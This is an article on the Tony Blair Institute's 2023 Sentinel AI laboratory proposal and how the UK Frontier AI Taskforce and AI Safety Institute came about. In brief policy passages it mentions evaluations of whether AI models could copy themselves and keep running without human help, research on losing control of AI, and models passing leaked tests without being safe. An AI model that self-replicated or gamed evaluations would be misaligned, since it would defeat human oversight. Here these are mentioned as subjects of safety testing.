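# The Tony Blair Institute's 2023 "Sentinel" Laboratory Proposal and the UK AI Safety Institute

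## British AI policy in spring 2023 and the authors of the report

Sentinel was the placeholder name for a national laboratory that would test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and work out how to control it. *A New National Purpose*, by Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, proposed the laboratory on 13 June 2023. The report came from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the policy organisation of the former Labour prime minister. Blair wrote the foreword with William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party. On 2 November 2023 the British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI models, and in February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute.

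The institute resembles the laboratory that the report proposed, which suggests that the report may have led to its creation. To judge that, readers need to know what ministers were already planning in spring 2023 and what the report's authors had called for before they wrote it.

### The March 2023 white paper

By spring 2023, British governments had a settled approach to AI, which Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace back to 2016 in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Parliamentary committees worried about bias and privacy, regarded superintelligent machines as a remote concern, and repeatedly concluded that existing regulators could cope. Ministers kept this approach in the National AI Strategy of 2021 and a policy paper of July 2022, by which time they called it "pro-innovation". After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, more people began to doubt that the approach was enough.

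On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK science and technology secretary, presented to Parliament *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal policy statement that usually precedes legislation). It set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them, each in its own field, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, but said they would drop this plan if the voluntary version worked.

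The reasoning was that risk depends on use. Donelan wrote that a chatbot poses very different dangers when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. On that view, the body that already regulates medicine should regulate the medical use. This approach is sensible for most AI, but it fits badly with foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that developers train on vast quantities of data and others then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind products like ChatGPT are the familiar example.

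The UK government wrote that researchers had reached no consensus on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. It acknowledged that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it, and that no single regulator's remit was likely to cover large language models directly. Ministers still judged that specific regulatory action would be "premature", because it would risk stifling innovation and slowing adoption. Instead, they proposed a central monitoring team, including computer scientists, to rank risks across the economy, even unlikely ones such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match humans at any intellectual task). Ministers also asked whether to track the computing power that developers use to train models, and raised the possibility of compulsory reporting for models over a certain size.

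The white paper had seven paragraphs and a case study on foundation models, but they contained almost no decisions. Tech Monitor reported complaints, from the Ada Lovelace Institute among others, that the paper contained no significant mention of these models, which is unfair if taken literally. In a more awkward passage, the government listed technical expertise in AI among the things many regulators lacked. Its plan relied on regulators to understand systems that, by its own account, the research community did not yet understand. The new central team was there to assess and rank risks, not to run experiments on models.

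In this field, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The models of most concern are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes with every major release. How deep a test can go depends on access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, study its internals and alter it, whereas an outsider with an ordinary account can only put questions to it and read the answers. Ministers adopted these terms later in 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* states plainly that AI risk needs more research.

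### Bodies to change and bodies to copy

The state already had AI institutions. The AI Council, a panel of outside experts, had advised ministers for about three years, including on the National AI Strategy. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the government to dissolve it. The report may not deserve credit for any later change to the council, because the UK government had announced eleven weeks before it was published that it would review the council's role. The Office for Artificial Intelligence was the unit inside government that prepared the white paper. Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked ministers to improve its foresight and make it quicker to react.

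The Alan Turing Institute, which the June report later attacked, was the nearest thing to a national AI centre. A group of leading universities set it up in 2015 with government money to work on data science and AI. Britain puts roughly 80 per cent of its non-business research through universities, against 45 to 60 per cent in comparable countries, according to figures that James Phillips, who co-wrote the June report, gave in a September 2024 Statecraft interview, *How to Build the British ARPA*. In *A New National Purpose*, a February 2023 report with the same main title as the June one, Blair and Hague (2023) argued that this reliance on universities was hopeless for frontier AI, because scattered academic groups could not compete without centralisation, first-rate engineers and billions of pounds.

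Their favourite counter-example was the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, led by Kate Bingham. It promised to buy vaccines in advance, backed several candidates because it expected some to fail, and quickly secured hundreds of millions of doses. Blair and Hague called it the greatest success of Britain's pandemic response and credited its exemption from normal government processes. They complained that Whitehall had learned nothing from it since. The analogy with AI has an obvious weakness, which Phillips (2023) acknowledged in *Mind games*, an article for the Spectator. Everyone knew that the goal was a vaccine and that it was urgent, but governments did not even agree that AI was a big risk.

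The other model was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder of high-risk research based on ARPA, the American defence agency (now DARPA) behind the forerunner of the internet. Phillips, who helped set ARIA up, explained to Statecraft how its freedom works. Most public bodies start with a business case that fixes what they will do in minute detail, years ahead, but ARIA's is essentially empty. Its founders chose the leaders first and let them decide on programmes, hiring and purchasing. The board and the chair are mainly responsible for the money, and ARIA is exempt from the normal procurement rules. To balance this freedom, the founding law lets a minister close the agency with a signature after ten years.

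ARIA lacked money. Blair and Hague put its budget at an average of £200 million a year, about a twentieth of DARPA's. Phillips gave a similar warning to Research Professional News, in *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury 'meddling'*, and added that government micromanagement could creep back in. For an AI laboratory, the legal freedoms would matter at least as much as the budget, because the laboratory would have to hire people whom private companies pay far more, and ordinary public recruitment could take six months.

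### The Tony Blair Institute and its money

TBI is very large for a British think tank. In *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, a New Statesman investigation, Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) reported more than 900 staff working in at least 45 countries and a turnover of $145.3 million in 2023. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two well-known competitors, had incomes of £4.3 million in 2023–24. Much of the difference comes from Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, whose personal foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021.

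Critics infer that TBI's enthusiasm for technology serves its patron. Geoghegan and Bulman drew on interviews with 29 current and former staff, most anonymous. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and work that felt like "tech sales", and one former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy. Two recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports. William Cullerne Bown, writing in the journal Renewal, describes a "pipeline" from Ellison through TBI to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI.

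TBI rejects this. A spokesperson told Geoghegan and Bulman that TBI and Oracle are separate entities that collaborate to help some of the world's poorest countries, and that TBI does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other provider. TBI says Ellison is one major funder among many. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, has said there is no conflict of interest and that the donations are ringfenced.

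Nearly all of the evidence concerns health records, public data and software contracts, and little of it concerns Sentinel. Oracle has no obvious reason to want a laboratory that tests other companies' models. But in the June report, Macon-Cooney and colleagues also called for ten times the planned increase in national computing capacity and for new public data infrastructure, and Oracle sells products in both markets. A reader who distrusts the funding has more reason to discount those chapters than the one on Sentinel.

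### The four authors, and what Phillips had already argued

The title page lists Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth as authors, with seven further contributors. The names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who wrote what. Geoghegan and Bulman found that Westgarth later worked inside DSIT on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan while TBI paid his salary. Phillips, whom the Spectator billed as a lead author, left the clearest record of earlier arguments.

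Phillips came to politics from neuroscience, with a Cambridge doctorate and a spell at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States. According to the notice for his seminar *Invert the order*, he and others called for a British ARPA in a 2018 Telegraph article. In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, published a blog post asking for "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. Phillips started there that April, a few months after finishing his doctorate, and served as special adviser on science and technology until September 2022.

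Phillips's first job was to look for flaws in the Covid response. The biggest one he found, which explains much about his later views, was a rule that any Covid test had to be at least as sensitive as PCR, the laboratory method, which officials credited with catching 99 per cent of infections. Phillips and the scientists he had been phoning replied that speed and scale matter too. A test that catches only half of infections finds far more cases when used on the whole country than a near-perfect test used on a few people. They had the argument ready in April 2020, and a meeting of senior scientists accepted it in July. Phillips told Statecraft that the officials in between lacked the scientific training to judge the argument, so they relied on official advice, and that the people who had blocked the change later took charge of carrying it out. He concluded that a government attempting something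 outside the consensus has to hire a new team that understands it. This is his own account, and it flatters him, but the lesson applies easily to AI.

Phillips wrote that his team in Downing Street also talked often to researchers at the leading AI companies, and heard that superintelligence was much closer than the public discussion suggested. Some of the researchers feared systems they could neither predict nor control. Phillips doubted companies' evaluations because a company tests its model only after building it, which does nothing to slow the race, and chooses its own testing partners. He wanted an independent body to appraise the risks, and mentioned an international laboratory as one way for governments to take control of development. He published this in October 2023, four months after the report, so it is better evidence of what he meant by Sentinel than of where the idea began.

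The February report, which covers science policy in general, is more useful for the origins of the proposal. Phillips co-wrote it, according to the notice for Phillips's seminar. Blair and Hague argued that Britain would decline unless it rebuilt government around science and technology as a "strategic state", and their recommendations ranged from digital identity and a single health-data system to merging pension funds. They wanted much more public research spending, a bigger ARIA and a network of "Lovelace" laboratories to invent new industries. TBI returned to the idea of these laboratories in *Fund a new network of public labs and give scientists control* (2025).

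Two of the recommendations look like early versions of Sentinel. In one, Blair and Hague asked for an elite public research effort modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI companies, mainly because they expected general-purpose AI to underpin public services and did not want the state to depend entirely on outside suppliers. In the other, they asked Britain to start and lead a multilateral scientific project at the frontier of AI, drawing on examples such as CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, so that the technology would develop safely and under democratic control. The national laboratory and the international safety mission were both in print almost four months before the June report, though in separate parts of a long chapter and for different reasons.

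Blair and Hague also urged ministers to look beyond sector-by-sector regulation, because general-purpose systems require more expertise than their users in any one sector will have. Five weeks later, the white paper chose sector-by-sector regulation. The laboratory idea also attracted little notice at first. Computer Weekly's fairly long summary, *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state*, focuses on the Treasury and digital identity and mentions neither the public AI laboratory nor the multilateral project.

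In May 2023, Phillips followed the February proposal, which had been about what the state should own, with a call for a state AI research arm staffed by people who had built the technology. Ministers had launched a Foundation Model Taskforce a month earlier, and Sentinel was published a few weeks later. His conclusion about staffing was much the same as the one he had drawn from the row over Covid tests.

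## What the Sentinel proposal said

### Why a laboratory

In the June report, Blair and Hague gave three reasons for the state to build its own AI research capability. First, competition between companies means that safety is not their priority. Second, companies that control advanced systems could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and perhaps more powerful than the state. Third, a government cannot effectively regulate something it does not understand and cannot predict. This last reason applies Phillips's lesson from the Covid tests to AI. Blair and Hague granted that many leading companies had behaved very responsibly so far, but did not want to rely on that continuing.

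As evidence of official ignorance about AI, the Sentinel proposal pointed out that the government's advisers had missed both the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and language models themselves until ChatGPT was headline news.

None of these premises by itself shows that a laboratory is needed. If companies neglect safety because they are racing, someone outside has to check their work, but a regulator with the power to fine them or a charity that runs tests could do that. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce later argued, rightly, that without evaluations from a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework", but that third party need not be a state laboratory. The worry about corporate power supports the idea even less. A state laboratory would do little to restrain a company that had become more powerful than the state, and the usual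 tools against private power are laws, taxes and competition policy.

The point about understanding is stronger, though the simplest remedy would be to hire engineers into existing regulators. In *AI and the Future of Britain*, Air Street Press' notes from the report's launch panel, an investor defended the white paper's reliance on those regulators.

Two claims elsewhere in the report supply most of the missing argument: nobody yet knew which tests of an advanced model were the right ones, and the few people who might find out mostly worked in private companies. A well-staffed regulator can apply an established test, but someone has to invent it first. If a dozen regulators each hired two or three of these people, none would have a team capable of serious research. That is a good argument for a single public research group with a lot of computing power. The other regulators would still be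 needed, because the white paper was right that risk also depends on how a model is used. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made the same point later that month in Chatham House's discussion *Global AI Governance*, comparing a frontier model to a car engine.

### What Sentinel would do

Sentinel's staff would look for ways to interrogate and interpret advanced systems, and devise regulation as they went. They would also develop measures to control and contain those systems, concentrating on the most capable models of the day. Some evaluations already existed, but the laboratory would have to decide which were worth using, invent new ones and choose which to keep secret. Secrecy can matter because developers train models on public text, so a published test can end up in the training data, and a model that has learned the test may pass it without being safe.

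Sentinel was also meant to keep the knowledge of Britain and its partners close to the frontier, so that their governments had a trusted source of advice. Blair and Hague suggested that it could assess whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years, and could help coordinate a slowdown. It was striking for two former party leaders to suggest this in June 2023, but they gave it one sentence and didn't say who would order the slowdown or what level of risk would trigger it. Elsewhere they recommended that companies report any training run above a threshold, such as the computing power used for GPT-4. Those reports would be an obvious basis for a warning, but Blair and Hague didn't assign them to Sentinel or anyone else.

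They also wrote, in their advice on foresight, that nobody could predict AI's progress precisely and that government should not become absorbed in trying, yet a two-year warning is a fairly precise prediction. The two passages are consistent if the warning is a rough probability that researchers keep updating, but ministers would still have to decide how high that probability must be before they act.

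The remaining objective was to fund alternatives to large language models. Blair and Hague thought that companies were concentrating on what they could sell most effectively, and that language models might prove vulnerable to misuse. They wanted researchers to invent interpretable algorithms that might offer similar capabilities more safely if scaled up. They had in mind the history of neural networks, which had been out of favour until about ten years earlier, particularly in Britain, where institutions had suffered as a result.

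This objective is in tension with another of their rules, that Sentinel should assess the frontier of capability rather than push it further "absent safety improvements". An interpretable algorithm as good as the best language models would be a big advance in capability, and every AI company would want it. The exception for safety improvements would presumably allow the work. Much would then depend on who judged whether safety had improved enough, and they did not say who that would be.

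### "Regulation is research"

The chapter's most original idea is that "regulation is research; research is regulation". In most regulated industries, the science came before the rules. Engineers can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, and inspectors can check a bridge against that figure. Blair and Hague argued that AI has no such laws or theories yet, and that researchers keep discovering new capabilities in existing models. A list of checks can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. Regulators need experiments to find out what to add, and the results determine what rules can sensibly require. Blair and Hague concluded that Britain needed a joint programme of regulation and research, and complained that the point had barely entered public discussion.

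The slogan goes too far in one respect, because experiments can measure how often a model helps someone make a weapon but can't settle how much of that risk the public should accept. A joint programme would also depend on companies for models and staff while judging their products. The report's main remedy for that sort of problem was a code of conduct for secondments between industry and government, which Blair and Hague wanted to be "not onerous".

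The proposal is less clear about whether Sentinel would itself regulate. The summary says Sentinel aims to become the "brain" for both a British and an international regulator, which sounds like an adviser. The main chapter says it would act "in part as an advisory system for regulation", and recommends that Britain establish an AI regulator "in tandem with Sentinel" in the medium term. But the proposal also sets a five-year aim for Sentinel to "form the international regulatory function across the AI ecosystem", which would make it a regulator. These statements fit together best if Sentinel would advise a separate regulator in Britain and grow into the international regulator.

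A company might show a scientific adviser a weakness that it would hide from a body able to block its product, but an adviser can't make anyone fix it. A new British regulator would also have been a clear break with the March white paper, whichever role Sentinel played.

Blair and Hague's wider position on regulation also varied between editions. In the online foreword, they proposed working with the European Union on a model of regulation aligned with American standards, but in the PDF foreword they wrote only of working with allies.

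### Getting hold of the models

Blair and Hague listed several ways for Sentinel to obtain models, from least to most forceful. Companies could pledge to hand over "the codes and other details of their models". Governments could reward cooperation, for example with public data for training new models. If enough countries backed the approach, disclosure could become a legal requirement, and international legislation could make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Participating governments could also refuse to take models above some level of capability until the companies had completed Sentinel's evaluations, which may mean that the companies would run the evaluations themselves.

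Only this last route has a deadline, the sale to a government, so a company could release a model to the public first and submit to evaluation later. Nothing in the list guarantees pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. "Codes" is also vague and need not include the model's weights, which Sentinel's researchers would need for any deep test, though perhaps "other details" was meant to cover them.

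The offer of public data is odd for a safety laboratory, because companies would be given data they could use to build stronger models in return for being inspected. It is also the only part of the Sentinel plan that overlaps with TBI's campaign for public data infrastructure, which critics connect to Ellison's money.

The legal powers would have to wait for other countries, which would have little reason to join a laboratory with nothing to examine. In its early years, the laboratory would therefore depend almost entirely on the voluntary pledges.

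### Members and models abroad

Britain would start the laboratory by itself and invite allies to join, rather than wait for them to agree. Members would share knowledge and staff. Blair and Hague wanted Britain to charge no premium for membership and to promise never to use membership as leverage in other negotiations, both of which were criticisms of the EU's handling of its Horizon Europe research programme. They thought Britain had an opportunity because Google DeepMind's London headquarters had drawn exceptional talent to the city. They believed that the EU lacked a comparable technical community and that the American government would probably hesitate to do public research of this kind.

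Sentinel would also recruit internationally. The Tony Blair Institute recalled the mathematicians and physicists who worked on security problems in the 1940s, and wanted the laboratory to attract people of that quality, along with lawyers, economists and philosophers.

The Tony Blair Institute wrote that Sentinel would "loosely resemble a version of CERN for AI". Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the Taskforce in June, had earlier called for a plan to turn AI companies into "a Cern-like organisation", in an article that Hillebrandt quoted in an online forum. Hogarth's plan would have absorbed the companies, whereas Sentinel would work beside them, which makes it less like CERN. CERN's members pool their money to build machines that no company wants to build, but AI companies already had the best machines. CERN also publishes its results, and Sentinel would have to keep some of its own secret.

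Blair and Hague's model for the regulatory side was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors can do this because the material is scarce, hard to make and countable. Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, discussed the same model that June in *AI #16*. He thought it had a chance if governments could control specialised chips the way they control fissile material, and that the problem would be far harder if they could not.

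Blair and Hague gave some evidence for the harder case when they noted that Meta's LLaMA model had leaked and that Stanford researchers had then used it to build something like GPT-3 for $600. Inspectors cannot count the copies of a leaked file. Blair and Hague also proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of computing power should check who their customers are. This is a step towards treating chips as the point of control, but they did not connect it to Sentinel.

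The other difficulty is membership, because the atomic agency includes rival powers, while the Sentinel proposal invited "allied countries". Blair and Hague wanted to engage China through a separate, loosely defined agreement on principles that nobody would legally enforce. An international inspectorate without access to Chinese laboratories would have a very large gap in its coverage.

### The four red lines

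Blair and Hague set four conditions for Sentinel and called them red lines, meaning the laboratory would probably fail if the government crossed any of them.

The Sentinel proposal said the laboratory would need enough money to work at the frontier of AI. It gave no budget, but cited as a reference the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind spent before its merger with Google, mostly on salaries and computing. It estimated that the British government was spending £200 million to £300 million a year on AI in total, so a laboratory on DeepMind's scale would have cost three to five times that amount. The proposal called it "better not to fund something at all" than to fund something that could not matter globally.

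The proposal's own examples weaken the case for a budget on DeepMind's scale. As evidence that public laboratories can do first-rate work, it cited Mila, the Montreal institute led by Yoshua Bengio, which ranked 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers on a relatively small budget. It also used Mila and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, to argue that lack of money did not explain the Turing Institute's record. Examining frontier systems may cost more than writing influential papers, but testing a model costs much less than training one, so Sentinel might not need anything like DeepMind's budget if companies did hand over their models.

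Under the proposal, the laboratory would also need freedom like ARIA's, with legislation and a funding structure modelled on ARIA's, and the ability to recruit top technical people. The public can tolerate a good deal of discretion in a research funder, but a body that might one day decide whether a company can sell its product would face demands for published reasons and a right of appeal. Meeting those demands would bring back some of the procedure that Blair and Hague wanted to avoid.

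The Sentinel proposal said the laboratory must be led by a technical expert, "such as the leader of a frontier-industry ...", and that the government should legislate if necessary to free this person from bureaucracy. The best-qualified candidates would therefore come from the companies under inspection. That may be unavoidable when most of the expertise is in private companies, but it makes rules on conflicts of interest more important.

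The last red line was a high level of information security, to stop dangerous models leaking to hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems inside the laboratory. Such security is hard to combine with an open invitation to other countries and visits from international organisations such as the OECD, because every extra person with access could leak something. Sentinel could have given members different levels of access, but Blair and Hague proposed such tiers for public computing power and not for the laboratory.

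### The Turing Institute's reply

To make room for Sentinel, Blair and Hague wanted the government to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's work on AI and redirect the money. The Turing Institute would keep its other work, especially on digital twins (computer replicas of physical systems). Times Higher Education left out the word "AI" when quoting this passage, which made the proposal read like a call to close the whole institute.

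They wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably" failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge, but they gave little evidence. They cited the comparison with Mila and EleutherAI, a blog post from a section of the Royal Statistical Society, and the near-absence of language models from the Turing's latest strategy. According to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, also called the Turing "at best irrelevant" to modern AI in Britain.

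Sir Adrian Smith, director of the Alan Turing Institute, rejected the criticism as "ill-informed" and told Times Higher Education that TBI had not sought a wide range of opinions. The acknowledgements partly support his claim. Blair and Hague thanked 18 people, including academics from Oxford and Cambridge and three researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute. But they listed nobody with a Turing affiliation and three people from DeepMind, a company that Sentinel would have examined.

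Smith defended the Turing as a body that applies AI to national problems, brings experts together and gives the government trusted advice, and he asked for significant investment in AI research. In the institute's strategy that March (Alan Turing Institute, 2023), he had described it as ready to lead in making AI useful to society. Neither statement addresses the charge that the institute missed language models. Reviewers later faulted its governance and value for money but still found good work there, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) and UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026).

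### Other reactions in 2023

LBC published a Press Association story with the laboratory in its headline, *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI* (2023). In it, Macon-Cooney commented mostly on infrastructure, talent and "the next generation of superstar companies", and mentioned safety only in passing. Verdict treated the report as a blow to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, who was promoting Britain as a leader in AI. Blair and Hague wanted funding on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, for AI and for science and technology generally, but Verdict reported that they wanted it to build the laboratory.

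Few people questioned the design of Sentinel. In *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, an interview for the technology site Sifted, Tim Smith (2023) pressed Blair on AI tutors that invent facts, artists' copyright and labels for deepfakes. Blair said more than once that he wasn't sure of the answer. The article mentions the national laboratory among the recommendations but includes no question about it.

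The investor writing for Air Street Press called the report well worth reading and welcomed its verdict on the Turing Institute, but he rejected much of the case for Sentinel. He wrote that nobody had shown how current systems would lead to a "God-like AI", and that large technology companies might favour regulation because it hurts their open-source competitors. The people thanked in the report include Nathan Benaich of the investor's own firm.

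AI safety circles were friendlier to the idea but said little about it. TBI's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, reproduced the Sentinel passage and asked for comments. It scored 88 points and drew two comments. One commenter called the report the most comprehensive set of policy proposals they had seen and singled out Sentinel. In *AI #16*, Mowshowitz noted Phillips's call for safe and interpretable algorithms but did not examine the laboratory. He was more worried about the government, whose announcements that week seemed to him to ignore extinction risk entirely.

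At the Chatham House event, which TBI helped to organise and The National (2023) covered on 28 June, the science and technology secretary, Chloe Smith, called the report "comprehensive" and praised its account of the technology's promise. She did not mention Sentinel in her recorded speech, which Chatham House transcribed. When the host asked what governments should do first, Blair said they should organise themselves properly. He singled out the recommendation that the Foundation Model Taskforce should report to the prime minister.

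## The Frontier AI Taskforce and how much it owed to the report

Ministers had promised almost the same thing seven weeks before the report came out. On 24 April 2023, they gave £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce and announced that it would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

In one chapter of the June report, Blair and Hague advised ministers on how to strengthen this existing Taskforce, and in the next they proposed a separate laboratory, Sentinel. The government never founded the laboratory, but over the summer it gave the Taskforce much of the work intended for Sentinel. As a result, the Taskforce came to look like the report's idea, even though it was older than the report.

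### From adoption to safety

The idea of a national effort on foundation models was even older. In December 2022 the AI Council, the panel that Blair and Hague later wanted to dissolve, wrote a memo urging the government to build national capability quickly. A subgroup led by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, followed the memo in April with a briefing, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). Ministers had already announced the Taskforce in their March update of foreign and defence policy.

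The Taskforce's main purpose at first was to help Britain build and adopt AI, and safety was secondary. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the £100 million would go on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities so that those services could benefit from AI. They also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they valued safety largely because people and businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it.

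On 24 May, Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats". The three executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, though mainly on improving public services. The statement also gave the Taskforce a role in developing approaches to AI safety, but in only one sentence.

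TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier account. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he persuaded each of them to let the Taskforce test new models before release. TIME attributed the question about the declaration to two people with knowledge of the meeting, but the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, didn't publish the declaration until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

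The access deal is better documented. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced on 12 June that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He also described the £100 million as money for AI safety and said no other government was dedicating as much. Ministers had set aside the same £100 million in April for infrastructure and procurement. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he had announced the autumn summit on AI safety the week before, during a trip to the United States.

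TBI published its report the next day. By then Sunak had committed the government to the most practical part of Sentinel, a public team to test private companies' models.

### Hogarth's team

Ministers named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair on 18 June. He had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018, and in March he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. The job was unpaid, and Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

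Hogarth recalled in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that Sunak had told him to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and to quickly build a research team that could help the government work out suitable guardrails. At the time, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April.

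Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in the field. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), on 7 September, he put the total at more than 50 years, up from three in June. He told the Lords five days later that this meant ten people. In the second report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), on 30 October, the total was 150 years. The measure is crude because one professor can add as much as several recent graduates, and it doesn't show whether the team can test a model well. But the recruits were impressive for a government department. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director while keeping his university post, and Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had led work on governing advanced AI. Hogarth said that private companies were offering such people ten times as much.

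Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Twelve days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament (2023), they said the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluation. They still described the original £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI.

The advisory board combined AI researchers with security officials. Its members included Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI; the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and a deputy national security adviser. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out that the board had no ethicist and worried that Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that it was early days and that the board included a practising family doctor. Lawrence, giving evidence beside him, said that a central group of specialists can absorb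 new expertise quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation.

By the end of October, Hogarth had also brought in eleven outside groups. ARC Evals, which had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and keep running without human help, worked with the Taskforce on risks from models slightly more advanced than the best then available. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on the risk of cyberattacks, and Apollo Research worked on the risk of humans losing control of AI.

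The Taskforce's researchers showed their first results at the summit on 1 November, in ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described one of them a week later in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). In it, a model gave less ambitious advice when messages suggested that the user was working class. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology, told the same hearing that much of the work had not yet been peer-reviewed. Sunak had announced in late October that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute.

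### What the government did with the report's advice

Blair and Hague made six main recommendations about the Taskforce and the advice around it. In late June, Blair singled out the recommendation that the Taskforce's chair should report to the prime minister, which had been official policy since April. Hogarth had already been chair on those terms for more than a week when Blair spoke. If Blair meant that the chair should report only to the prime minister, the government didn't agree, because Hogarth continued to report to the technology secretary as well.

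Blair and Hague wanted an urgent review of the £100 million budget because it was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget. The figure did not change in June or September. In November, Mian told MPs that the £100 million covered the current financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding at that level until the end of the decade to provide certainty. That comes to about £50 million a year. Hogarth's researchers had gained a long guarantee, which helps with recruitment, but not the larger budget that Blair and Hague had wanted.

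The government clearly refused one request. Blair and Hague wanted the Taskforce to be strongly protected from Treasury processes and to have the freedoms of the Vaccine Taskforce, through legislation if necessary. Ministers seemed to offer something similar in June, when they promised Hogarth the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority". But the September progress report ended with a note that the Frontier AI Taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's most senior civil servant was accountable for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls and the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy applied.

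Hogarth hired quickly under those rules, which counts against the report's argument that such a body needs special legal freedoms. He had the prime minister's backing instead, and Sunak released a senior Downing Street official, Ollie Ilott, to run the organisation. Such backing can get a body started quickly, but a law would have lasted longer because it would not have depended on the prime minister staying interested.

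Blair and Hague recommended that the Taskforce start with an exploratory phase, looking for places where it could be useful before settling on a mission. It would then take its priorities to the prime minister for approval and pursue them as single-mindedly as the Vaccine Taskforce had pursued vaccines. They warned that setting a precise mission too soon would build current assumptions into the work.

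The government did almost the reverse. Sunak had pointed the Taskforce towards safety before the report came out, and Hogarth concentrated on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He called this "a sequencing challenge" and told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the opportunities would follow once his team had got to grips with the dangers. In his experience, start-ups that try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing. The summit due in November also left him little time for open-ended exploration.

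The evidence on secondments is mixed. Blair and Hague proposed a "tour of duty", in which technical experts and executives would spend a year in government and officials would spend time in AI companies. Hogarth did bring in outsiders on flexible terms, including the two founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, who came on secondment to develop tests of social harm. But DSIT had hired Rajkumar from his doctorate in April, before the report came out, and neither progress report mentions officials going to AI companies.

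According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), some of the institute's staff now call their time there a "tour of duty". This doesn't prove the report's influence, because Blair and Hague had themselves borrowed the idea from the United States, and the chairman of the Commons committee used the same phrase in 2023 about Clifford's ten weeks on the summit.

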